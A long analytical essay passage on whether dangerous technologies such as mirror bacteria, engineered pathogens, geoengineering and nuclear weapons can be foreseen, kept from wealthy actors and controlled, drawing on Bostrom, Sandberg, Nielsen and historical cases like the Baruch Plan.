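The writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible. Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. Sandberg also cites Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told Ufimtsev that his work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

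Maxim understood his gun but was wrong about how governments would respond to it. The censors had sound physics in front of them and did not see what somebody could build with it. Their mistake is more worrying for a regulator, because their job was to spot military uses and the Cold War gave them reason to be alert.

Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger follows from a feature that defines the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could tell long before anyone built nuclear weapons that they would be more destructive than conventional ones. The same applies to experiments that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, because the danger comes from the property the researchers are trying to produce.

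Gradual progress also makes dangers easier to foresee, since earlier versions of a technology show roughly what later ones will do. Sandberg thought it very foreseeable that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would lead to new scams and disinformation, because they extend what older language software could do. Anyone who follows the falling cost of DNA sequencing can likewise predict that keeping one's genome private will become almost impossible.

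If a technology spreads slowly or unevenly, people can watch its effects and correct them, as car makers did with safety features. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to make much safer aircraft. This kind of learning doesn't work against an existential risk, for the reason Bostrom gave when he rejected trial and error.

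A regulator may be able to infer from a technology's defining feature how powerful it could be, but not how hard it would be to make. For example, knowing how much energy the nucleus held did not show how hard it would be to build a bomb.

### Mirror life

Mirror life, a proposed kind of synthetic organism, is a good recent test of these conditions. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones, and a mirror organism would reverse both. Such an organism could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might one day build one in a laboratory.

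In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argues that immune systems depend heavily on the handedness of molecules and might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not eat it. It could still feed on some common nutrients that have no handedness. In the worst case, it would spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

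The evidence for this is indirect, since no mirror organism exists. Experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibody production. The Russian-language kz24.news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* mentions that British science advisers were less certain, because reversed molecules might also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Adamala and colleagues think a mirror bacterium might not need any special means of infection. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and the gut, and are harmless mainly because the immune system then kills them.

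Mirror molecules interest drug developers because the body does not easily break them down. The same defining feature would make a mirror bacterium hard to kill, and the danger, if it is real, comes from this.

Progress towards mirror life has also been gradual enough for scientists to estimate how far off it is. Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away. Two of them, writing for Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years, and James Smith, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image systems, supports caution but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to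 make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*). The mirror molecules made so far don't show how harmful a mirror organism would be, because they cannot reproduce.

Slow diffusion would not help, because the first organism to escape could cause a catastrophe before anyone had the chance to learn from small accidents.

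The danger of mirror cells took a long time to recognise, even though they have a defining feature. Louis Pasteur discovered molecular handedness in the 19th century. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Katarzyna Adamala was one of four lead researchers on a major grant of this kind, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. A few scientists had already raised the dangers, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly, and most of those who eventually did so began as sceptics. The obstacle was a lack of analysis rather than a lack of facts. It helped that the group that did the analysis included immunologists and ecologists as well as the people who wanted to build the organism.

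The scientists recommend that nobody be allowed to pursue mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They also want to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules for research or medicine, or on most work on synthetic cells.

Their advice amounts to giving up one narrow technology rather than waiting for protection, because the protection gap might never close. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. A strain that could live only in the laboratory would not be safe either, because someone could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Giving up the technology would sacrifice little, since chemists can make the useful mirror molecules by other means.

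### The response to the warning

Scientists seem to have followed the advice so far. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs, has organised meetings in Manchester and Paris. It also asked the US National Academies for a workshop on the science, risks and governance of mirror biology, whose proceedings appeared in 2026. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore that September. Mint reports that the voluntary halt has held, and attributes this to the field being small, the lack of commercial money and the pioneers' willingness to abandon their own work. But this has been an easy test, because less than two years have passed and the goal was at least ten years away.

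*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises the US government to begin now on laws and treaties, which take a long time to arrange. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, this is urgent because there are few reliable early warning signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

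The United States Government (2026) has since adopted a policy against research whose potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. It will stop funding seven categories of experiment that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote quoted in Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) extends the funding ban to the creation of mirror organisms. The policy covers only federally funded research. It takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). In September 2026, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet banned mirror-life research by law, and that scientists disagreed about whether governments should.

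The policy also changes how officials identify dangerous work. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones are based on the potential consequences of the research. This approach can cover organisms that nobody has made yet, which a list of known pathogens can't, but it requires researchers to predict the consequences of their work, and they may lose federal funding for up to five years if they get it wrong.

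In the Chinese article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Researchers complain that they can't tell beforehand whether an experiment would break the rules. The 40 projects the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) asks agencies to adopt objective criteria, which would make their decisions easier to predict but not necessarily more accurate.

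False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed experiments are dangerous, and reviewers catch nine of them but also stop 5 per cent of the harmless ones. They would stop about 500 harmless experiments, or roughly 55 for every dangerous one they caught. That may be worth it if any of the nine could have killed millions of people. But some of the 500 would have been work on vaccines and treatments, so stopping them would lengthen the protection gap.

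### Mapping technologies in advance

Mirror life came to attention because scientists were already trying to build it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a more systematic search for dangerous technologies. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a random process, in which people wait for a black ball and then try to control it with surveillance, policing and global governance. He would rather identify such technologies in advance and leave them undeveloped. For this he wants a technology tree, like those in strategy games, that shows what each technology depends on and which branches are dangerous.

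The objection is a little unfair, because Bostrom's textured balls already allow for warning signs. Ćirković accepts that the map could count as part of the extra risk assessment Bostrom recommends.

Ćirković compares the makers of such a map to a good car mechanic, who can't describe all of a car's tens of thousands of parts but knows what each group does and which parts tend to fail. He thinks technology is well suited to mapping because engineers develop it in steps they can explain, usually from existing technologies. They can also work out which future machines known physics would allow. For the forecasts, he suggests methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation, and cites their use in the aerospace industry.

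The comparison with a mechanic overstates how well people can recognise dangerous technologies in time, because a mechanic has seen many cars of the same model break down, while nobody has watched many civilizations develop the same technologies.

Ćirković considers the objection that the range of possible technologies is too complex to map, since a technology nobody has predicted probably has only faint links to existing knowledge. He replies that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Orville Wright said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris, and von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. But these examples also count against him, because Wright and von Neumann are the sort of experts who would have drawn the map.

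Mapping one branch is more realistic. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters to help map the likely routes to mirror life, the bottlenecks along them and the possible effects of regulation. But they are starting from a known danger, and finding one that nobody suspects is much harder. A map made in Moscow in the 1960s, for example, would probably have left out stealth aircraft.

### Information hazards

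A good map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Bostrom calls the risk from spreading true information an information hazard. Ćirković does not discuss this problem, although his article contains an example. In 1914 H. G. Wells predicted nuclear warfare in his novel *The World Set Free*, and according to Ćirković the prediction inspired Szilard, who had the idea of the chain reaction 19 years later.

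Publishing a warning can still be the safer choice. *Confronting risks of mirror life* came with a 299-page technical report, and *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the two, argues that people can avoid the threat only if it is common knowledge. Some researchers were already working towards mirror cells and would have carried on if nobody had told them of the danger. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Kalra and her co-authors also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills exist worldwide and secrecy would make rival states suspicious of each other. They acknowledge that somebody might pursue mirror life in the belief that it would make a controllable weapon. But anyone who read the 2024 warning and wanted to make a mirror bacterium would have needed a decade or more and a great deal of money, which gives governments time to respond.

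Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be different, since anyone who learned the secret could use it the same day. Whether to publish depends on how quickly and cheaply a reader could misuse the information, and on how many people have to know about the danger to prevent it. A map could name a danger without giving the steps, but that might still reveal too much, since some of the physicists in Bostrom's story worked out the secret from less.

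### Technologies of mixed effect

Even people who know what a technology does may disagree about whether it is dangerous or protective. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which seems purely defensive, would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer feared retaliation might strike first. Nielsen gives several such cases. A direct link between brains and computers might help people keep up with advanced AI, or it might let companies and governments control them. Bostrom's list of things to avoid includes geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, but others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous; some are sure the technology is defensive and others are sure it is offensive.

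AI safety research is a particularly awkward case. Sandberg thinks work on AI alignment, which tries to give AI systems safe goals, is a very clear candidate for acceleration. Nielsen thinks some of this work has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence and may have done more harm than good. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, and therefore more profitable to develop. AI companies often argue that they have to build better systems to make progress on alignment. Nielsen accepts this for aligning a particular system, but expects this approach to lead to far more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

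Suppose a safety method lowers the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence by two percentage points, but also brings superintelligence three years closer. If each lost year of safety research adds one point, as McAleese guessed, the method raises the risk by one point overall. The same method would be worth having if it brought superintelligence forward by only one year.

GiveWell's *Differential technological development* shows how easily AI's classification as dangerous or protective can change. This 2015 post set out early thinking at the Open Philanthropy Project, whose staff considered their ability to predict such things "highly limited" and presumed by default that technological progress is good. The post uses a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, with 5 percentage points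 of that from advanced AI. Spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, the other 14 points amount to about 0.16 points a year. If safe AI would remove the other risks, getting it a year earlier lowers the total risk unless the lost year of preparation adds more than 0.16 points to the risk from AI. In the post's example, someone thinks that 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk. A lost year then adds only 0.125 points, so faster AI counts as protective.

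This result is fragile. On the same assumptions, faster AI becomes dangerous once the risk from AI exceeds about 47 per cent of all the other risks combined, and in the survey it was already 36 per cent. GiveWell's author had little confidence in the survey's numbers and concluded that the net effect was unclear.

Nielsen asked in 2024 whether differential technological development is well enough defined to be useful. He accepts that some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, clearly reduce risk. But the idea is meant to help with new technologies, whose long-run effects on risk are often very complicated. He suggests using independent evaluators with varied backgrounds who regularly reconsider their judgements, and studying which past technologies had surprising consequences.

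Sandberg replies that a kind of judgement can often be unreliable and still be sound in some cases. Solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new, long-lasting environmental toxin would fairly obviously be bad. Mirror life is a better answer to Nielsen because it does not exist yet, and several scientists who had hoped to create it now think nobody should. However, it is an unusually easy case, because its benefits are small and most of the danger comes from a single property. A funder can refuse to fund mirror life without classifying every other technology.

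For the rest, Nielsen is tempted by a just-in-time approach, in which people respond to dangers that are imminent or that they can model well. This would work for a technology like the Comet airliner, whose failures were visible and limited, but not for one whose effects are hard to predict and impossible to reverse. Going by GiveWell's figures, advanced AI could be such a technology.

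## Denying access to everyone, including the rich

Recognising a dangerous technology protects people only if authorities can also keep it from anyone who might misuse it. Premise 4 requires them to do this even when the person can pay almost any price. Four barriers can prevent access: the technology's price, the knowledge required to make it, the materials and equipment, and the need for legal permission. Money removes the first completely and weakens the others to different degrees.

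### Price, knowledge, materials and permission

In *Doomsday on the Cheap*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses the atomic bomb to show how far a high price can limit access to a technology. In 1945, gold weighing as much as the Hiroshima bomb would have cost $5 million to $6 million, while the bomb's uranium cost well over $1 billion. Even an efficient modern programme needs expensive infrastructure. But Wellerstein thinks a few multinational corporations could probably build a bomb if governments let them use the technology freely, so something besides price must be stopping them.

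Secrecy has been a weak barrier. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) cites this as a possible example of harm done by well-meaning people. A rich person can also hire people who have the knowledge.

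Restricting materials and equipment has been a stronger barrier than secrecy. Sandberg says nobody managed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but governments could restrict raw materials, processes and key components because the engineering is so demanding. If no lawful seller exists, a billionaire has to pay for a whole supply chain, which takes years and is hard to hide. Such restrictions fail when the ingredients are ordinary goods. Bostrom thinks restricting materials works very well against some threats but is useless against a weapon made of glass, metal and batteries.

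Governments can deny access most directly by withholding legal permission. After the Second World War, the United States took nuclear technology out of the free market, and a drafter of the Atomic Energy Act called the field "an island of socialism in the midst of a free-enterprise economy". Withholding public money is a much weaker barrier. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but according to Sandberg, private funders continued to support it, and some states paid for it to keep it from moving overseas.

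The barriers also depend on one another. Wellerstein observes that when materials are cheap, knowledge is the barrier that matters, which is why computer viruses are far more common than atomic bombs. Biology may be moving in the same direction. Scientists have built living polio viruses from a genetic sequence stored on a computer. The work was cheap, but Wellerstein thought in 2013 that it still took an expert with about a decade of experience on similar problems.

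### Kahn's doomsday machine

In his 1965 book *On Escalation*, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that could destroy the world and asked how much its price would matter, going step by step through possible prices. Wellerstein quotes the passage.

| Price in 1965 | What Kahn expected |
|---|---|
| $10 | Destruction is almost inevitable, and the only question is whether it takes minutes or years. |
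| Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars | The situation is still hopeless, because enough blackmailers and psychopaths have that much money. |
| Millions to tens of millions of dollars | The situation is much better, because few people or organisations can pay, but the prospects are still very dark. |
| 10 to 100 times more | The situation improves by another order of magnitude. |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | Only the largest nations can pay, and the machine probably has no direct effect on international relations. |

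The last row was an estimate of what such a machine would have cost. Kahn thought nobody was likely to build one at this price before a crisis, because the project would be so conspicuous, and that nobody could improvise one during a crisis. If the machine cost $10, he thought only an absolutist elite with a complete monopoly on the knowledge could conceivably prevent disaster, and he doubted that even this would last.

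Kahn's argument depends on how many people can pay each price, and that number has grown since he wrote. Wellerstein multiplies the prices by about ten to adjust for inflation, so the last row now starts at roughly $100 billion. Several people have fortunes larger than that. Most of their wealth is in company shares, and investors would notice if they sold that much, but large nations are no longer the only ones that could raise the money. The third row now covers tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which any of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires could afford.

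Prices can also fall quickly. Wellerstein reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome dropped from about $10 million to about $10,000 in four years. Reading DNA is not dangerous in itself, but writing it has also been getting cheaper. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) point out that each fall in price adds a disproportionate number of potential buyers, because moderately rich people far outnumber very rich ones. Using a figure for the US wealth distribution, they calculate that halving a price roughly triples the number of people who can pay it (2^1.59 ≈ 3). By the same rule, a tenfold drop in price multiplies that number by about 39. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and this kind of rule describes wealthy people better than the whole population, but wealthy people are the relevant buyers while the technology is still expensive.

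### How risk grows with the number of actors

If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the annual risk is about 0.1 per cent with ten actors and 9.5 per cent with 1,000. Over a protection gap of 30 years, the cumulative risk is about 3 per cent with ten actors and 95 per cent with 1,000. Nobody has measured *p* for any technology of this kind, so these figures show only how strongly the risk depends on *n*.

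Imperfect restrictions achieve most while few people can use the technology. If there were 1,000 actors, shutting out 90 per cent of them would lower the yearly risk from 9.5 to 1 per cent. If there were 100,000, a catastrophe would be almost certain within a year, and shutting out 90 per cent of them would still leave a yearly risk of 63 per cent. Bostrom thinks there may be several years in which only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could use a new biological technology destructively, and that screening job applicants more closely could then make a real difference.

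That period may be short. In Shovelain and Turchin's model, the number of capable actors grows exponentially as prices fall, and they suggest that costs in biotechnology and AI halve about every two years. In one of their examples, making each actor ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe therefore delays the danger by only about five years.

The formula assumes that nobody learns from failed attempts. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the safety of advanced AI systems, rejects the same formula as a model of risk from many AI subsystems, partly because developers may notice a failed attempt and tighten their controls. Police and regulators can respond to human attackers in the same way. This helps only if somebody notices a failed attempt before the first success.

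The formula also treats all actors as equally dangerous, although wealth can make an actor much more dangerous. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson's 2020 model of biological attacks, in which an attacker must complete a series of steps, such as implementing an idea, testing it and evading capture. Resources make each step easier. Suppose there are five steps. A poorly funded group with a 50 per cent chance at each step completes all five 3 per cent of the time. A well-funded group with a 90 per cent chance at each step completes them 59 per cent of the time, which makes it about as dangerous as 19 poorly funded groups.

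Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the few powerful actors pose a greater risk than the many weak ones, although they accepted that this could change if the steps became much easier. If they are right, a price barrier excludes the people least likely to succeed without stopping those most likely to.

Few powerful actors seem to want a catastrophe. According to FJehn, a 2023 review by Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman looked for terrorist groups with both the will and the ability to destroy humanity, and found none. A rich person is more likely to cause a catastrophe by misjudging the consequences of something that seemed worthwhile than on purpose.

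### Well-meaning people who act alone

This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of *N* actors wants to carry out a project only if it would do good, but has to estimate its value. If the true value, *V*, is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake when the error in their estimate is greater than −*V*. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance of this is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four actors does about 50 per cent of the time.

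Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but it took only one person, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin did not intend this, so checking his motives would not have prevented it.

The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If their judgements are perfectly correlated, they act like a single person. In the earlier example of 20 laboratories, each with a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a project, the chance that at least one goes ahead then falls from 88 to 10 per cent. If they all rely on the same report half the time and judge independently the rest, the chance is about 49 per cent. Experts read the same journals and often share assumptions, so the formula probably overstates the risk.

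However, correlation also has dangers. People who share a source can all make the same mistake, so nobody objects and a regulator sees a reassuring consensus. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that a general bias towards optimism makes mistakes more likely even when only one person can act. People with destructive motives may also influence each other. Bostrom suggests that one nuclear attack by an individual would make the idea more prominent and could lead to more attacks.

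People who know about the curse can allow for it. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how favourable an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, if the project's value and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. The actors could also agree to abide by a majority vote.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fully rational people would make this allowance without any agreement. A scientist deciding whether to publish a possibly harmful paper should reason that the decision matters only if no other scientist would publish it, and that the others' reluctance is evidence against publishing. In the post's example, each of 15 scientists has a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether publication would do good. If they all follow their own judgement,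 a harmful paper is published 99 per cent of the time. If they are rational in the post's sense, a scientist who favours publishing does so only about 15 per cent of the time, and the post's equations give a chance of about 43 per cent that somebody publishes the harmful paper.

That is a large improvement, but 43 per cent is still far too high if the paper could cause a catastrophe. The caution would also leave a beneficial paper unpublished about 18 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can reason this way in most cases. Successful entrepreneurs may be especially unlikely to do so, because markets reward people who back ideas that most others think worthless.

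Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes that observation about markets, but he thinks society copes well with most individual misjudgements. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for development, because later tests are meant to catch them. In his view, the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of enormous harm. Technologies that threaten civilization often fit all three descriptions.

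National law is not a complete safeguard either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys their own country's law, the unilateralist's curse applies to countries instead of individuals, and the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. A rich person can afford to move the project there.

### Wealthy actors in practice

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had a great deal of money and members with scientific training. When it tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, it could pay for laboratories and equipment, but its staff could not produce an effective weapon. It released material in and around Tokyo that it hoped would kill many people, but nobody is known to have died. It had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which its members used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

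This is good evidence that a lack of practical knowledge can stop a rich group for a time, but it is only one case, and biological tools have improved a lot since. Wellerstein guessed in 2013 that it would be a few decades before an average medical student could make a biological weapon in an ordinary university laboratory, and he found the pace of change alarming.

Aum also seems a poor example of the apocalyptic residual, although Bostrom thinks it would probably have used nuclear or biological weapons if it had obtained them. According to FJehn, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the sarin attack and concluded that they had not wanted to wipe out humanity. They expected others to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. A group with that aim would have reason to avoid a weapon that nobody could survive, though it might misjudge what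 its weapon would do. Aum's attacks were not an existential threat, but a similar group today might seek engineered pathogens, which could be.

*Stratospheric aerosol injection* is a form of geoengineering that would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Armstrong calls it very cheap and easy for any country, and thinks most cities could afford it. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. Someone with $100 billion could pay that for more than 40 years.

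A private programme would still have trouble with equipment and permission. Smith and Wagner found no existing aircraft that could carry enough material to the necessary height of about 20 kilometres, so the funder would have to develop a new fleet and fly it from airfields for years. Other governments would notice, and the host country could ground the planes at any time. Armstrong also thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start such a project over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries are used to settling these matters by negotiation.

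Private companies have nevertheless entered the field. In 2022, the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. In response, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025 and said it would deploy them only at the request of governments. Make Sunsets shows that a small company can act before a country has a rule against it, but neither company shows that a private funder could cool the planet without a government's help.

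Aerosol injection mainly tests the permission barrier. It is not obviously an existential danger, because sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so the cooling would end soon after a government stopped the flights. The worst outcomes would probably be indirect, such as a war over who controls the climate, or rapid warming if a large programme stopped suddenly after many years.

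*Embryo editing* changes a future child's genes in a way that the child's descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. Sandberg notes that he did this without state oversight. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. His punishment may deter other scientists, but it came after the children had been born, and it would have been no use if the experiment had been capable of causing a global catastrophe.

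Wealthy investors are now interested in embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced about $30 million in funding in 2025 for research into whether it can be made safe. American law lets private funders pay for laboratory work on embryos, but Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would lead to a birth. A company that wanted to go further would therefore have a reason to find a more permissive country. A clinic needs far less equipment than a fleet of high-altitude aircraft, so it is much easier to move.

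Embryo editing shows how little a national ban may do to stop people who can pay for treatment abroad. It is not an existential risk at the scale any clinic could offer. A mistake could seriously harm the children and their descendants, but the harm would not spread to everyone else.

### DNA synthesis as a service

Bostrom's proposal to leave DNA synthesis to a few monitored companies is meant to restrict rich and poor alike. Anyone with enough money can now buy a synthesis machine, but under his plan even a billionaire would have to order from one of these companies. The company can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It can then refuse to make it, however much the customer offers to pay.

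Bostrom also suggests licences for amateur biologists, and background checks and monitoring for the staff of some laboratories. These measures would cover people who already have the equipment and do not need to order anything.

Having few providers matters for the same reason as having few actors. If each of 100 providers has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of filling a dangerous order by mistake, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63 per cent. With five providers, it is about 5 per cent. Each of the five would handle more orders, and so might make more mistakes, but a government can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than 100.

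Existing rules are much looser than this. In 2024 the White House published a framework that told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that screen their orders. It depended on that funding for influence, so it had little hold over a billionaire who paid for private research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. British government guidance issued in October 2024 asks providers to screen but does not legally require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty, but the European Parliament and the member states have to agree before such a proposal becomes law. Providers also differ in whether they screen and how thoroughly.

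None of these rules limits the number of providers or stops customers from owning their own machines. Experience with them can show whether companies can recognise a suspicious order, but not whether Bostrom's arrangement would work.

A rich person could also get around the arrangement by buying or founding a provider, because screening applies to customers and an owner does not have to place an order. Monitoring would therefore have to cover the company itself, for example by sending records of everything its machines make to an inspector whom the owner can't dismiss. A developer of a new technology is even harder to monitor, because there is no seller and the regulator may not know what to look for. FJehn thinks a highly destructive and easily usable weapon is much more likely to come from a well-funded company or laboratory than from an amateur.

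Armstrong worries about large technology companies for a different reason. They can release an innovation to many people at once, and if it becomes popular before its harms are clear, governments may find it politically impossible to withdraw it. These companies already have the money, experts and equipment, so the only remaining barrier is the need for legal permission. This barrier works only if the government requires permission before the work begins and can check what happens inside the company.

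## What past bans and controls show about enforcement

Premise 5 is that authorities can enforce the restrictions until protection is in place. No government has had to guard a technology that one person could use to destroy civilization, so the evidence comes from bans and controls on less dangerous technologies and products. Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen of these, including controls on nuclear weapons and Canada's long ban on margarine.

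Sandberg found that bans can hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body makes and enforces the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when a ban has to bind many regulators, developers and customers. He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight".

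These are patterns rather than laws, and Sandberg does not say how many of the favourable conditions a ban needs. Here is a rough scoring of six cases:

| Technology and start of control | Large, visible facilities? | Few want it? | One body decides? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (treaty in force 1970) | Yes | No | Partly | Four more countries have built them, and one of the four gave them up |
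| Biological weapons (1975) | No | Mostly | No | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Strong encryption (US export rules, 1990s) | No | No | Only within the US | The software spread worldwide, and the US relaxed its rules in 2000 |
| Chemical weapons (1997) | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Members destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but Syria hid some weapons and went on using gas |
| Human reproductive cloning (national bans, late 1990s) | No | Yes | No | Nobody has confirmed a birth |
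| Blinding lasers (1998) | No | Yes | No | Few states have shown much interest |

Where demand for a technology is strong, control has depended on facilities that somebody could find and on governments willing to act together. Weak demand seems to be enough by itself to keep a technology rare, since cloning and blinding lasers have stayed rare without either of those conditions.

### The Baruch Plan

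In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the new United Nations debated whether to put nuclear technology under a single international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the negotiations and find that governments considered no plan as radical for any other weapon in the 1940s. Both superpowers offered plans, but they disagreed above all about sequence. The Americans wanted inspection and control in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first.

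The idea of proceeding in stages came from Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war. In November 1945 he proposed that countries begin by sharing basic science through a UN agency. Inspections would follow, with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and factories, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. A month later the State Department loosened this plan so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Secretary of State James Byrnes then omitted key passages about the stages from the version he presented in Moscow. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

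In March 1946, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced a much more detailed scheme, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be far ahead of the others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the report set no date for the country to stop making them.

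Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage and could pull out after seeing the results, so Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a hidden American veto.

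Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. In his view, Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs for most of the process.

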